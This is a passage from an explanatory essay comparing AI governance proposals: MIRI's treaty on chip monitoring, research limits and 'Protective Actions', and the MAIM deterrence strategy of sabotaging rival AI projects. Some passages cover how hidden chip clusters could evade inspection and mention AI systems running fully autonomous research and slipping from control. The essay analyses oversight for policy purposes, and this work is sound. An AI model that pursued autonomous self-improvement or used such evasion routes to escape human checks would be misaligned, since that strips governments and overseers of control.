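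This matters more now than it did in August 2025, when it wasn't obvious that running existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. METR has since found that AI is probably responsible for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. If governments adopted the treaty today, they would have to check what companies use their existing models for, not just whether they are training new ones. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder to verify and needs more invasive controls. Their conference version, published in July 2026, still has the same training limits.

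### Finding and watching the chips

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities declared to the technical body. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect very few individuals.) Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models. Inspectors would monitor the facilities with cameras and power measurements, and might rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's account. They might also require the connections between chips to be slow enough to prevent training a model but fast enough to run one. If they couldn't verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

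The 16-chip limit fits the training limits fairly well, since a cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform the prohibited 10²⁴. The difficulty is finding somewhat larger clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about chip speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

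The treaty therefore also relies on whistleblowers to reveal secret projects. It would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Members could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for one.

The council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so under the current draft either country could block an inspection of its own site. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their spies and satellites, but a cheating government might well prefer looking suspicious to getting caught.

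### Stopping research as well as training

Plan A requires companies to publish their research, whereas the MIRI treaty would prohibit much of that research. Members would ban or closely monitor research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training across many small clusters, and better AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

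To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them. They expect intelligence agencies to notice any large secret effort, but concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without being detected.

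They don't like restricting research, but think the treaty would fail without restrictions. Citing Ho and colleagues, they say that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. Suppose dangerous AI takes 10²⁶ operations with today's methods. At that rate, it would take 10²⁴ in just over four years, and anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in two years. To spread that hundredfold reduction over 30 years, the restrictions would have to hold efficiency gains to about 17% a year. Research would have to move at roughly a seventh of its normal pace for the full 30 years.

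Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The head of the technical body could respond to such a discovery by lowering the limits immediately, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. But if the limits kept falling, they would eventually cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

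### Using force against a country that refuses

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to deal with every country that has enough chips and skilled researchers.

The treaty would first use incentives to get countries to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor the machines for making them. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country this way, with sanctions if necessary.

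If that fails, the treaty allows "Protective Actions". When there is credible evidence that a country, member or not, is developing superintelligence or is about to, any member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military force. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in an emergency. The attacker has to explain publicly what it is doing and what would make it stop, and it may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government. The Executive Council reviews each action, but can do so after the attack.

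Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a country that never joined would not be bound by that promise. This matters a great deal if that country has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons.

The treaty has a similar difficulty with its two founders, the United States and China. If China cheated, the council could hardly authorise penalties by consensus, so the United States would have to decide alone whether to attack Chinese data centres. China would face the same decision if the United States cheated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and call deterrence core to the agreement's effectiveness.

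A member of the AI treaty could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would still be subject to Protective Actions afterwards. These rules may not restrain a government determined to leave, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Such a government might also need little time to build something dangerous, because the AI treaty lets chips keep running. Dismantling all AI chips and the factories that make them could add a decade or more to that time, but Scher and colleagues decided that the benefits of today's AI were worth having less warning.

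### What the MIRI authors concede

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also admit that governments could abuse some of its powers, since monitoring data centres and tracking researchers would be useful to an authoritarian. They argue that the present course is worse in this respect, because one to ten people might control superintelligence.

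Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They therefore describe stages that could lead to one, starting with a joint declaration, some information sharing and early research into verification. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would be about as modest as that first stage. The treaty does nothing about a less careful developer that builds dangerous AI before the later stages begin, and Scher and colleagues say every year of delay makes chips harder to track.

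### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use it to gain permanent dominance. If every power knows this, each has a reason not to seek that dominance. They call the arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

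The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that under MAIM a state threatens to sabotage its rival's project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack.

Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin covertly, for example by interfering with a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At each step the rival would have a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose that governments discuss in advance what they consider intolerable and let one another inspect their projects.

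None of this requires anyone to adopt an alignment solution. A careful developer may even be at risk, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys one government could frighten the others as much as one that obeys nobody. If the leading company in Karnofsky's scenario used its aligned AI to pull further ahead and defend the world, rival states might well see this as a bid for dominance and respond by attacking.

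On the other hand, MAIM doesn't depend on persuading anyone that misaligned AI is dangerous, because even a government that dismisses the danger doesn't want to lose its data centres.

### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

Such a threat works only if states can tell when a rival has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people. This is the extreme form of recursive self-improvement that Amodei thinks no company should attempt.

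MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that tests the proposal against a checklist from deterrence theory, argues that this red line is too close to the danger. Companies hand research over to AI gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a rival can say the line has been crossed. And once the research is fully automated, superintelligence might follow too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years to react. They add that a somewhat vague red line can still work, since no country has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though it is unclear exactly how the United States would respond.

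Recent events support MIRI's point about gradual change. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that it might not notice a significant acceleration of its own research until after it had happened. A foreign intelligence agency would presumably find such an acceleration even harder to detect, especially in a secret state project, which would not publish filings as Anthropic does.

Inspections would make a bid for AI dominance easier to detect, and "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but can't get them unless it can already threaten the rival for crossing it. The state could threaten something else, such as the rival's trade, but then the plan would depend on more than sabotaging AI.

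### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easy to sabotage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings that are hard to put underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Sabotage may hurt a project without stopping it. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the ones it could have reached. An AI project might spread its chips across many sites with different hardware and operators, and its staff could cut the power when they noticed an attack. In the war games the essay's author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress.

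If effective computing power grew fourfold each year, as in Shulman's example, an attack that destroyed 11% of a project's compute would set it back by about a month. Destroying three-quarters would set it back by a year, and the attacker would have to do this every year to keep the project where it was. A hidden project would be even safer, because attackers would have to find its data centres first. One advantage of the MIRI treaty is that it would gather the chips into known places before anyone had to attack them.

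### Whether a delay is enough to deter

A state that expects sabotage might continue its AI programme anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who note that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it destroyed, so it may as well take the chance.

Suppose a state gains *G* if its bid succeeds and suffers an additional loss *C* if sabotage stops it. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, the bid is worth making on average unless *C* is more than a ninth of *G*. The threat of sabotage might deter a state that only wants a better economy. But a state that believes that superintelligence would let it dominate the world, or that a rival is about to dominate it, may be willing to risk losing some data centres. MIRI's essay concludes that the threat would then have to include attacks on things other than AI, which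 are much more likely to lead to war. It also notes that many leaders dislike risk and might not gamble on a project that will probably fail, even if the expected gain is positive.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that can't be deterred. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. Its rivals would also learn its intentions from its refusal to negotiate, and could then consider stronger measures.

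### Whether it would start a war

The risk of war depends partly on which kinds of sabotage remain possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would risk nuclear escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja say states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.

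This advice conflicts with most of the safety plans in earlier sections. Hobbhahn and Anthropic, for example, want companies to protect their models from states. A company secure enough to keep Chinese hackers from stealing its models would probably also be hard for them to sabotage, which under MAIM could make a missile strike more likely. The company's precautions would look to Beijing like preparation for a bid for dominance.

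False alarms are another danger. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and that spies recognise nine out of ten real bids but also mistake one in ten harmless projects for a bid. Out of 200 projects, they would identify 9 real bids and wrongly accuse 19 harmless projects. If each led to an attack, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit a country that wasn't bidding for dominance, and that country might hit back.

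Hendrycks and Khoja say that such objections are really about the race to superintelligence, which would make states attack one another whether or not anybody had named the arrangement. Their reply has some merit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues, without relying on MAIM, that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Clear steps and regular talks should be safer than improvised attacks. But the policy itself adds a risk, because a government that has announced it will sabotage dangerous projects may feel it has to act on weak evidence to stay credible.

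Governments might also do too little. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticise the proposal. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states have enough foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival's AI, or that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks, and that automated research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

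### A careless country that doesn't want to dominate

MAIM is designed for rivals seeking world domination, but a less careful developer may not be seeking it. For example, a middle-sized country's national AI company might be a year behind the leaders and want to sell software. If the company fully automates its research, it crosses the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja think even the country's allies would be alarmed, because they too would suffer if the company lost control of its AI. They would have good reason to threaten sabotage, and the government to listen, since it stands to gain much less than world domination.

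But suppose people still direct the company's research, and it trains a dangerous model without testing whether the model is aligned. The company hasn't crossed the red line, and no great power fears being dominated by it, so MAIM gives other countries little reason to act until they believe the model could cause a catastrophe. They may be unable to tell, because the danger comes from tests the company didn't run rather than from activity they could observe.

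The same gap exists inside the great powers. If a careless American company doesn't do enough to alarm China, only the American government can stop it, and MAIM doesn't require the government to do so.

The MIRI essay proposes moving the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Other countries can observe both activities, and both happen before any developer, ambitious or careless, has built a dangerous model. The drawback is that countries would also have to give up some useful AI. This kind of deterrent would look a lot like the MIRI treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that threats will eventually lead to enforceable agreements with inspections, and they see MAIM as a way to get through the years until then.

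### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

Threatening to destroy data centres does little to deter terrorists and criminals, because most of them don't have any. "Superintelligence Strategy" therefore proposes a separate non-proliferation policy for these groups, covering chips, model parameters and safeguards.

Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from diverting them, much as they do with nuclear weapons materials. Chips that report their own location would make this easier. Companies would protect the parameters of dangerous models from theft and build in safeguards so that customers couldn't use the models to make weapons.

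These measures suit a world in which a few companies run the dangerous models on their own servers. They would be much easier to introduce than a treaty, because each government can start with its own companies, and several leading companies already have such safeguards. Security against criminals also fits with MAIM better than security against states does, since it needn't make a project much harder for a great power to sabotage.

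But they do little about open-weight models already in use, since tracking chips only limits how large a model someone can run or retrain. The MIRI treaty has the same gap for models that predate it, although it would stop developers from training and releasing more capable ones. Under "Superintelligence Strategy", governments would have to persuade or force every developer of a dangerous model to keep its weights private, including the Chinese companies that now publish the best open-weight models.
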